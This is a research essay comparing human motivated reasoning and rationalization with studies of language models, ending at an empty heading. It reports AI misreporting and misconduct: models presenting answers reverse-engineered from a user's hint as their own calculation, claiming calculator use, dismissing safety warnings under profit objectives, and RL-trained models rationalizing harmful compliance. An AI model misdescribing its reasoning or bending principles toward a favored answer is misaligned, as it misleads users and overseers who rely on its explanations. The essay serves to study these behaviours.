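In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning models wrote before a decision with the explanations they wrote after one, using the same dilemmas. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups, which differ in size, age, gender, fitness or social status. Another model sorted the reasons into those about consequences, such as saving more lives or more years of life, and those about duties, such as treating people equally or protecting the vulnerable.

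About 62% of the reasons given after the decision concerned consequences, and 38% concerned duties. In reasoning written before the decision, the split was 53% to 47%. On average, this earlier reasoning favored duties only in the dilemmas about gender and, by a small margin, social status, although the abstract says that it favors duties. The shift toward consequences after the decision appeared in all four groups of dilemmas.

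Models made different choices depending on whether they reasoned before or after deciding. When the groups differed in size, they chose to save more people about 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they decided first. The later explanations were therefore often explaining different decisions, so the contrast with earlier reasoning doesn't by itself show that models were giving respectable reasons for a choice already made, much as people bring up harm when they defend a moral verdict. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on learned associations with traits such as age or status, then construct a case from consequences. This fits their data, but they didn't test it. They also found that reasons given before deciding were better predictors of how often models saved the larger group than reasons given afterwards, which is modest evidence that the earlier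 reasoning is closer to the real causes.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' choices match their principles. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Most adults reason around stage four, by appeal to rules and social order. Language models classified more than 600 responses that thirteen models gave to six dilemmas, and placed 86% of them in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people.

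For most models, the stage of the reasons broadly matched the stage assigned to the choice. The overall association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of stage three or four, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. The gap between reasons and choices was smallest in large models trained to reason.

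A weakness of the measure is that Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not choices. Someone can refuse to steal a drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for a universal principle, so the refusal alone doesn't identify a stage. A real mismatch would suggest that the stated principles didn't determine the choice. But a match wouldn't show that they did, because a model could learn which principles usually accompany which choices and produce both from the same training text.

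### When models describe themselves correctly

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models a task much like the one in which people chose between homes and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. They invented 100 characters with random preferences, each for one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, might want a small condo with low ceilings. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on 50 choices by each character, without stating the preferences. They then used the models' new choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights.

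The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation. After further training on correct reports about some characters, the correlations for other characters rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

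Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the correlation of about 0.80 for people choosing homes. But the models, unlike the people, had been trained to give correct reports. The human figure was also an average of separate correlations for each person, whereas the models' figures pool the attributes of many characters. Still, the result shows that a model can describe a fairly complex influence on its choices, including one that nobody had described to it.

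How it does so is unclear. The first round of training may have taught the models facts about the characters as well as a way of choosing for them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that an accurate report could then come from retrieving such a fact rather than from monitoring the decision. A model that has learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings can say so without examining how it chooses for him, much as a person may report a plan from memory.

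The training also improved reports about new characters, whose preferences the models had to guess. These correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The benefit therefore extends beyond preferences the researchers had installed, but an outsider might guess many of these weights too, since most people would expect price to matter when someone buys cereal.

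Models sometimes meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard for introspection, which is to do better than an outsider. Plunkett and colleagues describe an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models could. A model might do this by working out its response internally and then describing it, which would tell us little about whether it knows why it responds that way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations more directly, by giving one model's explanation of its answer to a second model and asking the second to predict the first's answer to a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and the paper also found signs that models' explanations of their own answers contained information an outside observer lacked.

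On other tasks, models have no such advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar failure with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Models could estimate their own temperature no better than another model's, so they may have been relying on general knowledge of how language models behave.

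## How do people reason toward conclusions they want, and why?

Suppose a heavy coffee drinker reads an article linking caffeine to a serious disease and decides the evidence is weak because the sample was small. The sample may well have been small, and that may really be why she doubts the article. But if she didn't drink coffee, she might never have looked for a flaw. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it is what the steering claim describes. A person favors a conclusion, and that tilts how she searches for evidence or weighs it.

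### Searching for a justification

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. Kunda proposes that directional goals work through ordinary thinking, by influencing which memories and rules of inference come to mind. The person finds material that supports the answer she wants, and sometimes combines that material into new beliefs that also support the answer. She doesn't notice that her search was biased, or that a different goal would have brought up other memories, so her conclusion seems objective to her.

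Kunda holds that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they give up the conclusion if they can't.

An experiment by Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong supports both parts of this account. They led some people to believe that introversion is desirable and others that extraversion is, then asked them for memories of their own behavior. People led to value introversion were more likely to recall an introverted memory first, and they recalled more of them. In a second study, they also recalled such memories faster. But people's views of themselves changed only to a limited extent. Extraverts still described themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to value.

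Klein and Kunda gave people opposite stakes in the same evidence. Everyone saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a trivia game, and others their opponent. The future opponents rated his ability lower than the future partners did, though still above average. They also thought that the average student was better at such questions and that luck mattered more. Both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive, so someone would need them to justify the lower rating to a neutral listener.

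Motives can also affect which rules people use, sometimes for the better. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people estimate the chance that it was. They are told how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are, but they usually ignore how common the cabs are. Ginossar and Trope asked some people to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer, and these people did use that information. Kunda points out that they may just have thought harder, rather than searched for a rule that would help their client.

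Wanting to be accurate doesn't reliably remove the bias. People who expect to justify their judgments to others are less swayed by first impressions, but only if they're told they will have to justify them before they see the evidence. Kunda suspected that people who want both to be right and to reach a particular conclusion may end up more biased, because they put more effort into finding a justification. Nobody had seriously tested this by 1990.

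### Looking harder at bad news

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people demand before they stop looking. In one experiment, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Those who liked him kept looking for something good to say. Those who disliked him turned over a few cards and "called it a day", according to a description quoted by Decision Science News.

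In another experiment, people tested their saliva with a paper strip, supposedly for an enzyme deficiency that could lead to illness. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. Some people believed that a change would mean they had the deficiency, and others believed it would mean they were healthy. The second group, for whom an unchanged strip was bad news, watched it longer and was more likely to repeat the test.

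Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) found something similar with arithmetic, in a study of "motivated numeracy". In a made-up problem like theirs, 200 people who used a skin cream got better and 100 got worse. Among people who didn't use it, 80 got better and 20 got worse. Only 67% of users got better, compared with 80% of the others, but the cream can seem to work because 200 is the largest number. Participants saw figures like these about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

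People who were good with numbers were more likely to get the skin cream problem right. On the gun problem, their skill helped much more if the right answer suited their politics. As a result, numerate people on the two political sides disagreed more than less numerate people did. One explanation is that people have no reason to calculate if they like the answer they see at first glance. If they dislike it, they look for a better one, but only those who know how to compare percentages will find it. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says that goals can unconsciously steer systematic analysis as well as gut reactions.

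Later results are mixed. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) cites several studies in which skilled reasoners showed a stronger link between their politics and their evaluation of evidence, and one exception, by Lind and colleagues. It also describes an earlier experiment by Kahan that used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. After taking the test, some people read that those who accept climate change score higher on it, and others read that they score lower. People on the left considered the test more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. The difference was largest among those who had scored highest.

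Thinking harder doesn't seem to remove partisan influence. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments on how far people follow their party's position on a policy. Giving people information about the policy reduced the party's influence, but getting them to think harder about it did not.

### Honest disagreement about evidence

Most of these findings could also arise because people reject evidence that conflicts with what they already believe, even when they don't want any particular answer. Critics of motivational research were already making this argument in the 1970s. Kunda raises the same possibility about earlier studies that used a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students tend to assume they are healthy, so a test result showing a deficiency would surprise them, and it is reasonable to check a surprising result.

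An invented example shows how far honest updating can go. Suppose that a good study of a handgun ban gets the right answer 90% of the time, a bad study is no better than a coin toss, and half of all studies are good. A supporter is 90% sure that the ban reduces crime. An opponent thinks there is only a 10% chance that it does. Both read a study which finds that it does. For the opponent, the chance that a good study would find this is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and for a bad study it is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the opponent should conclude that

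$$P(\text{good study} \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.18}{0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.26.$$

The same calculation for the supporter gives 0.62. The two disagree sharply about the quality of the study, even though neither has reasoned badly or wants a particular answer.

The opponent should also become less sure, because the chance that the ban works rises from 10% to about 21%. So a low opinion of a study doesn't show that a person has ignored it. In a 1987 study by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced by an article about the dangers of caffeine than other women were. But as Tappin and colleagues point out, they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially.

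In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), the same three researchers apply the objection to two common designs, which they call Outcome Switching and Party Cues. In Outcome Switching, everyone reads about the same research methods, but the reported result suits either one side or the other. In Party Cues, everyone reads the same information, but with an endorsement from one party or the other. Although researchers assign the versions at random, changing the result changes both how welcome it is and how well it fits a person's earlier beliefs, so the experiment can't separate the two. The objection applies to both of Kahan's studies and to a famous experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more faults in the study that went against them.

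Some designs avoid the problem by giving people a stake that isn't evidence about the answer. In Klein and Kunda's study, whether a man would be a participant's partner or opponent was no evidence of how much history he knew, so a difference in prior beliefs can't explain the result. The caffeine study only partly avoids the problem, because Kunda couldn't assign people to drink coffee. But men presumably had the same beliefs about caffeine as women, and men who drank a lot of it were no more skeptical than other men. Among women, heavy drinkers were more skeptical only when the article described the risk as serious.

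Another solution is to measure people's beliefs beforehand and calculate what they should believe afterwards. In Tappin and colleagues' first study, 501 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each rating they saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was correct two times out of three. Later they rated the statements again. By Bayes' rule, "true" should double the odds and "false" should halve them:

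$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{signal})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times 2 \ \text{ or } \times \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Someone who starts at 60% should therefore move to 75% or to 43%. Political bias would mean moving too far when the news is good for her party, or not far enough when it is bad.

Across two such studies, Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more politically biased. The high scorers' updated beliefs were closer to the Bayesian answer. This is strong evidence against the idea that skilled reasoners are always more partisan. It is weaker evidence against Kunda, who expects bias when people have enough material to build a case, because a one-word signal gives them almost none. In one study she reviews, men who knew only a few of a woman's preferences, in things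 like food and color, rated her no more favorably when they expected to date her than when they expected to meet her only briefly. The Bayesian method also takes people's starting beliefs as given, so it can't detect wishful thinking that had already shaped those beliefs.

The case for motivated reasoning is good in general, because some experiments assign the stakes at random. It is weaker in politics, where people's stakes and beliefs usually go together. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, Williams (2023) still thinks motives explain the political findings better. On this account, supporting a party makes people want to advocate for it, so they unconsciously act as its press secretaries.

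### Arguing with other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. A tendency to search for one side's arguments would be a serious defect if reasoning existed to help a person find the truth, but it is useful in an argument. A person who wants to persuade needs arguments for her own side and can rely on the other person to look for arguments against it. It also takes less effort to offer the first reasonable argument that comes to mind, and improve it if someone objects, than to perfect a case in advance. Listeners, however, need to be careful, since a speaker may be trying to mislead them. The theory, which extends the social links in Haidt's model, therefore predicts that people will be lax about their own arguments and strict about other people's.

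According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Mercier and Sperber's 2017 book describes reasoning as a kind of intuition about reasons, rather than a separate system that supervises intuition. The book attributes to reasoning the biases that people blame on intuition.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested the predicted double standard with a version of the choice blindness trick. People solved a set of logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other participants, but one was their own. Among the people who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in the other.

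Participants judged their own argument better when they thought it was someone else's. They rejected it more often if its answer was wrong than if it was right, so they weren't simply hostile to other people's views. But for the trick to work, they also had to believe that they had given a different answer, and some may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to that answer. That would show that people defend whatever they take to be their own position, but not that they examine other people's arguments carefully. The percentages also leave out everyone who noticed the switch, and these people may have been more attached to their arguments.

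Other evidence suggests that people choose reasons, and even options, with an audience in mind. Sacha Altay and Mercier describe an experiment by Briley and colleagues (2000) in which some people had to justify their choices. This made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. In both places, people shifted toward choices that others there would find easier to accept.

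The theory easily explains Kunda's dispassionate observer, who stands in for the listener a person may later have to convince. It explains less well why people believe their own arguments, since a speaker could persuade others without believing what she says. A common answer is that people are more convincing when they believe what they say.

### Learning from one's own acts

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, starts from cases where people change their minds to fit what they have done. In one experiment that Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two vacation destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. People also think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it. These changes look like mistakes, since betting on a horse doesn't improve its chances.

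Cushman's explanation is that many human acts don't come from reasoning but are sensible anyway. Evolution shaped our instincts, reward shaped our habits, and generations of other people shaped the norms we follow. All of them contain information about the world that a person may never have put into words. Rationalization, in this view, extracts that information in three steps:

1. The person acts from instinct, habit or a norm.
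2. She infers the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational.
3. She adopts those beliefs and desires and uses them in later reasoning.

For example, certain seafood is taboo for pregnant women in Fiji. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but women avoid them because of the taboo, not because they know about the toxins. A woman who rationalizes her own behavior might conclude that the fish are dangerous. She could then work out that she shouldn't give them to a baby or a sick relative either, which the taboo doesn't cover.

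The second step is an inference from an act to its possible reasons. Cushman writes it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{belief}, \text{desire} \mid \text{act}) \propto P(\text{act} \mid \text{belief}, \text{desire}) \times P(\text{belief}, \text{desire}).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that a rational person with that belief and desire would act this way. The second is how plausible the belief and desire were beforehand. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes sees one and jumps back. The numbers in this example are invented.

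| Belief and desire | Plausibility before | Chance of jumping back | Product | Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes bite, and she wants to avoid injury | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 53% |
| Snakes are harmless, but she wants to keep away from them | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 26% |
| Snakes are harmless, and she doesn't mind them | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 21% |

Before she jumped, she thought it most likely that snakes were harmless and didn't bother her. Now her best explanation for the jump is that they bite. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would also explain it, but that belief was so implausible to begin with that its probability stays near zero.

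Her explanation of the jump is false, because she jumped on instinct and had no belief about snakes. Cushman calls it a useful fiction. The self-knowledge claim is true of her, and she acted before she came up with reasons, but nothing in the calculation favors a conclusion she wants. So this kind of rationalization can happen without steering.

Cushman also goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, claiming that when people guess wrongly why they made a choice, the guess changes what they want and do afterwards. Cushman cites evidence that people choose an object more often after choosing it once.

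### Is it useful?

Cushman thinks this theory and the argumentative one are compatible, since rationalization could have more than one function. In a commentary printed with Cushman's article, Altay and Mercier reply that the two make different predictions. If people rationalize to make better decisions, it shouldn't matter much who is watching, and the resulting beliefs should usually be accurate. But people are less likely to rationalize what they do in private. And in a classic experiment, people who had told someone that a boring task was fun later rated it as fairly enjoyable, which made their beliefs less accurate. Altay and Mercier think people stick to their rationalizations because a stated reason is a commitment, and breaking it would damage their reputation.

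Altay and Mercier also ask why only humans would rationalize if it helps with decisions, since other animals have instincts and habits too. But Cushman cites evidence that other primates also come to prefer what they have chosen, which is hard to explain by a concern for reputation. The two sides also disagree about what rationalization changes. Altay and Mercier say it affects only explicit beliefs, the kind a person can state to others, while Cushman points to changes in later choices.

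Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, argue that rationalization could escalate. Someone who walks her dog along the road instead of the river path, without knowing why, may decide that she is afraid of the path. The next day she has both the original impulse and the fear. If she keeps rationalizing, the fear grows until the path terrifies her.

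The snake example has a related problem. Two of the three explanations make jumping back reasonable, and their combined plausibility is 79% after the first snake. If the woman jumps back from a second snake and repeats the calculation, the figure rises to 97%. But the same instinct caused both jumps, so the second gave her no new evidence. To avoid this error, she would have to know that the jumps had a common cause, which she can't know if she mistakes her instinct for a reasoned choice.

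Stanford and colleagues also cite experiments in which moral judgments distorted people's factual beliefs. People thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were identical. Arguments that changed people's view of whether the death penalty is morally defensible also changed their view of whether it deters crime. Stanford and colleagues suggest that rationalization benefits a person by making her motives more coherent, so that others can predict what she will do and are more willing to cooperate with her.

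Berthelette and Kalbach raise a separate difficulty about habits. They argue that when a habit works as intended, the person already has the belief and the desire behind it. Someone who switches on the light as she enters a room knows what the switch does. When the habit misfires, as when she switches on the light in a sleeping baby's room, the act isn't a good guide to anything. A partial answer in Cushman's article is that people forget why they formed a habit, or never noticed. A tennis player who always runs to the net after serving may discover only on reflection that this wins her points, and can then plan around it.

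Two other commentaries question how much the theory covers. Dahl and Waltzer's is titled *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive*. If they are right, psychologists have exaggerated how common rationalization is, and it needs a less ambitious explanation. Their view fits the evidence that people often describe their choices fairly accurately when the options really differ. Ellis and Schwitzgebel object that explaining a past act isn't the typical case of rationalization, and that Cushman's account obscures the harm rationalization can do. For example, a person who wants to keep some money may look for reasons why it is really hers before she acts. She is defending a conclusion, as in Kunda's studies, and that conclusion may contain no accumulated wisdom to extract.

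Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes does harm and claims only that it helps on average, which nobody has measured. The average matters because rationalization can change preferences even when the act being rationalized contains no useful information. In the vacation study, the experimenters made up people's supposed choice between Thailand and Greece, so it contained no information about either place, but people still changed their preferences. Cushman expects people to ignore an act that was obviously a mistake, such as jumping away from a rubber snake, but doesn't say how they would recognize a less obvious mistake.

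## Do models reason toward conclusions they are already disposed to reach?

Klein and Kunda gave people a stake in an answer by telling them that a stranger would be their partner or their opponent. A language model may lean toward an answer because the prompt suggests it, because training made it more probable, or because the model gave it earlier in the conversation.

When a model's reasoning reaches a conclusion the model already favored, the model may have just used the information it had. If the prompt says that an expert chose B, that is a reason to think B is right. Or the model may have a bias, meaning a fixed tilt toward some kinds of answer, such as "no". Or its reasoning may have a goal, in the limited sense that the model uses whichever facts or arguments lead to the same conclusion. A bias and a goal can also work together, if the bias determines the conclusion and the model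 then adjusts its reasoning to fit.

### Working back from a suggested answer

The trigonometry problem with the suggested answer of 4 comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Anthropic's researchers published in their Transformer Circuits Thread. They used the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the same tracing method as in the addition example. The chain of thought read like a forward calculation, but inside the network the model had started from the suggested answer and worked back to an intermediate value that would produce it.

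In a simplified example, suppose the last step is to multiply a cosine by 5, and the model can't work out the cosine. Dividing 4 by 5 gives 0.8, so the model writes that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 and confirms that the answer is 4.

The researchers also gave the model the problem without a suggested answer. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research, the model wrote that it had used a calculator when it had only guessed. Both replies therefore misdescribe how the model reached its answer, but the model reasoned toward a target only in the first, where it had been given a suggested answer.

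Working back from a target is sometimes appropriate. When the same model had to write a line of verse rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the line began, and "rabbit" then influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Writing rhymes requires this kind of planning, but the user with the trigonometry problem had asked for a check, and a check can't test an answer if it takes its numbers from that answer.

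The suggested answer was also information, since a user who says 4 may well be right. The model could have used it openly by writing that the cosine must be about 0.8 if the user is correct. Instead, it presented 0.8 as the result of its own calculation. This looks like reasoning toward a goal, and the tracing shows the mechanism unusually directly. But this is a single case, and the researchers say they selected examples where their method worked.

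Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied the effect of suggestions on a larger scale, in three models with four to eight billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from four sets, covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then again with a hint toward each of the options in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer that the model had supposedly already given, or a tag marking one option as correct. They sorted nearly all the responses into three types:

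| Response | Answer without a hint | Answer with a hint toward B |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

Motivated responses were most common with the supposed earlier answer and least common with the tag. Hints changed more answers on common-sense questions than on algebra.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes on cases where the chain of thought didn't mention the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated responses from the rest with scores of 0.65 to 0.82 (0.5 is guessing). Readers have trouble telling motivated responses from aligned ones because both end at the hinted answer. On that task, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the whole chain, and probes applied at the end of the chain did better.

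Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could recover which option the hint had favored. In one middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, but they show this pattern for only one model, one set of questions and one kind of hint. At the end of the reasoning, probes could often recover the hint even when the model hadn't followed it, so its presence in the activations doesn't prove that it influenced the answer.

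The word "motivated" is also stronger than the method justifies, because the classification compares two answers and ignores the reasoning between them. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. It then learns that an expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over the other options, chose B. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(B \mid \text{expert chose } B) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times \frac{0.2}{3}} \approx 0.84.$$

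Switching to B is the right response, but Mirtaheri and Belkin would count it as motivated reasoning. The probes could also be detecting that the model is unsure, or that the hint disagrees with the answer it would otherwise give. A model's failure to mention the expert supports the self-knowledge claim, but evidence of steering has to come from the content of the reasoning. For example, when Cox and colleagues pushed a model's activations toward "plausible", it wrote that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

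### An objective instead of an answer

A prompt can also favor a conclusion without naming one. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight reasoning models act as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document that contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace accidents rise from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator notes that four is still below the number at which the company must tell the board.

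Some prompts gave no objective, while others said that the assistant's primary objective was to maximize profitability and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious ones. The profit objective raised the share of responses that accepted the expert's reassurance by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

More than 99% of the chains of thought acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit objective, but the objective changed how the models argued about money. A financial argument can support an investigation, because accidents are expensive, or oppose one, because investigations also cost money. With the profit objective, the share of chains using a financial argument to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, while the share using one to support action fell from 56.0% to 46.1%.

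The paper calls the parallel with Kunda's account of human reasoning exact, which overstates it. In Klein and Kunda's study, the stranger's role was irrelevant to how much history he knew. But a company's objective is relevant to what its assistant should recommend, so some of the change may just be models following instructions. The objective doesn't affect how dangerous the factory is, yet the models rated the problems as less severe when they had the profit objective. However, the paper acknowledges that the severity rating didn't distinguish harm to people from harm to the business.

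In a follow-up with four models, a safety objective had almost no effect, though it should have made the models more cautious if they were reasoning toward whatever conclusion their objective favored. A profit objective made them more permissive by 8.3 points, one combining profit and safety by 6.4, and one asking for reasonable diligence by 6.1. The last two effects fall just short of statistical significance, but the pattern suggests that businesslike language in general may make models more relaxed about ambiguous warnings, which would be a bias rather than reasoning toward a goal.

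The effect also varied greatly between models. It was 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. When o4-mini had more room to reason, the effect shrank from about 20 points to 3. This differs from Kahan's finding that people who were better with numbers disagreed more along political lines, but the o4-mini result comes from a preliminary test with ten trials per condition.

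### Contradictory answers without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for biases that the prompt had not introduced. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films, and then asked the same questions with the two things reversed, so that answering "no" both times was a contradiction.

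For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example they print, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is not. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example for that question, it didn't mention hemispheres and wrote that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

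Each model answered both questions in each of 4,834 such pairs ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least five points. And the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

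| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are not estimates for current models. The lowest rates were also uncertain. A check by hand suggested that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous, which is higher than the best models' rates. The 0.04% figure represents two pairs, and that version of Claude often declined to choose, giving no clear answer at least once on 27% of questions. The version with more room to think did so on 6.5%, and sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or "no" instead.

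The bias toward one answer seems to exist before the model starts reasoning. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe applied to the prompt accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how often different types of question got a "yes", including types the probe hadn't been trained on. The bias probably doesn't come only from training on human preferences, because a related Llama model without that training had a higher rate of unfaithful pairs (3.25% against 2.09%).

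The path from the bias to the answer is less clear. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only a change in the stated facts, such as when a model gave the same film two different release dates. The wording of the question may simply have affected which date the model recalled, and the model may then have reasoned correctly from a wrong date. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

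In about 18% of unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, as it did with the river and the salt flat. These cases look more like reasoning with a goal than faulty recall, since the model used whichever standard supported the answer it was leaning toward. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the pairs, and it agreed only moderately with other raters on these finer categories.

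The same researchers found a related pattern in mathematics. One competition problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for $n = 1$, tried one combination for $n = 2$ that failed, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every $n$ above 1. The answer was right, but the model had checked only that one combination for $n$ above 1. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 classed steps like this from their own solutions as illogical. Trouche and colleagues' participants were likewise stricter about their own arguments when they thought someone else had made them. The models may write such steps because they already favor an answer, but a model that has run out of useful ideas could write the same thing.

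Reasoning doesn't reliably remove a bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), when four small models explained their reasoning before choosing between options, the estimated effect of an option's position grew in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example). In the fourth, the effect reversed direction and became stronger. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalize the bias or introduce a new one. Neither explanation would require the model to have a goal of choosing the first option.

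### Rewards that conflict with later instructions

Researchers can test for steering more cleanly if they create the disposition themselves. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests, to recommend safe or risky options, or to recommend immediate or delayed payoffs. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 replies, and training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The score depended on the answer and on correct formatting, not on the quality of the reasoning.

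After training each copy, Howe and Carroll gave it a list of principles that favored the opposite behavior. For instance, a copy trained to recommend immediate payoffs had to consider long-term benefit. They repeated this test at successive stages of training to see how the reasoning changed.

As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often. They still discussed the principles, but increasingly reinterpreted them or played down the conflict. One model that was supposed to favor long-term benefit recommended the immediate payoff, partly because "I may not even need it in a year". Another justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

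Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers rated 50 of the same replies, matching Gemini's score exactly on 27 and coming within one point on 46. Motivated reasoning can also mislead a small model that is checking whether the principles were followed.

These results are good evidence that a trained disposition can steer reasoning. The reward was not evidence about which option was better, so the models weren't just using available information. The copies trained toward safe and risky options distorted the principles in opposite directions, as we would expect if their preferences steered their reasoning. The principles hadn't appeared in training, so the models had to adapt their arguments to them.

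What the models learned is less clear, because training rewarded whole replies, including the reasoning. A model may have learned to write arguments for immediate payoffs, rather than to reach a conclusion in their favor by any available means. The prompts also made rationalization easier by having the model say which answer it thought was correct before it applied the principles, in every setting except harmful requests. When Howe and Carroll removed this step, the models followed the principles more often, but in most settings they still followed them less as training went on. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one fairly small model.

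### Holding on to an earlier answer

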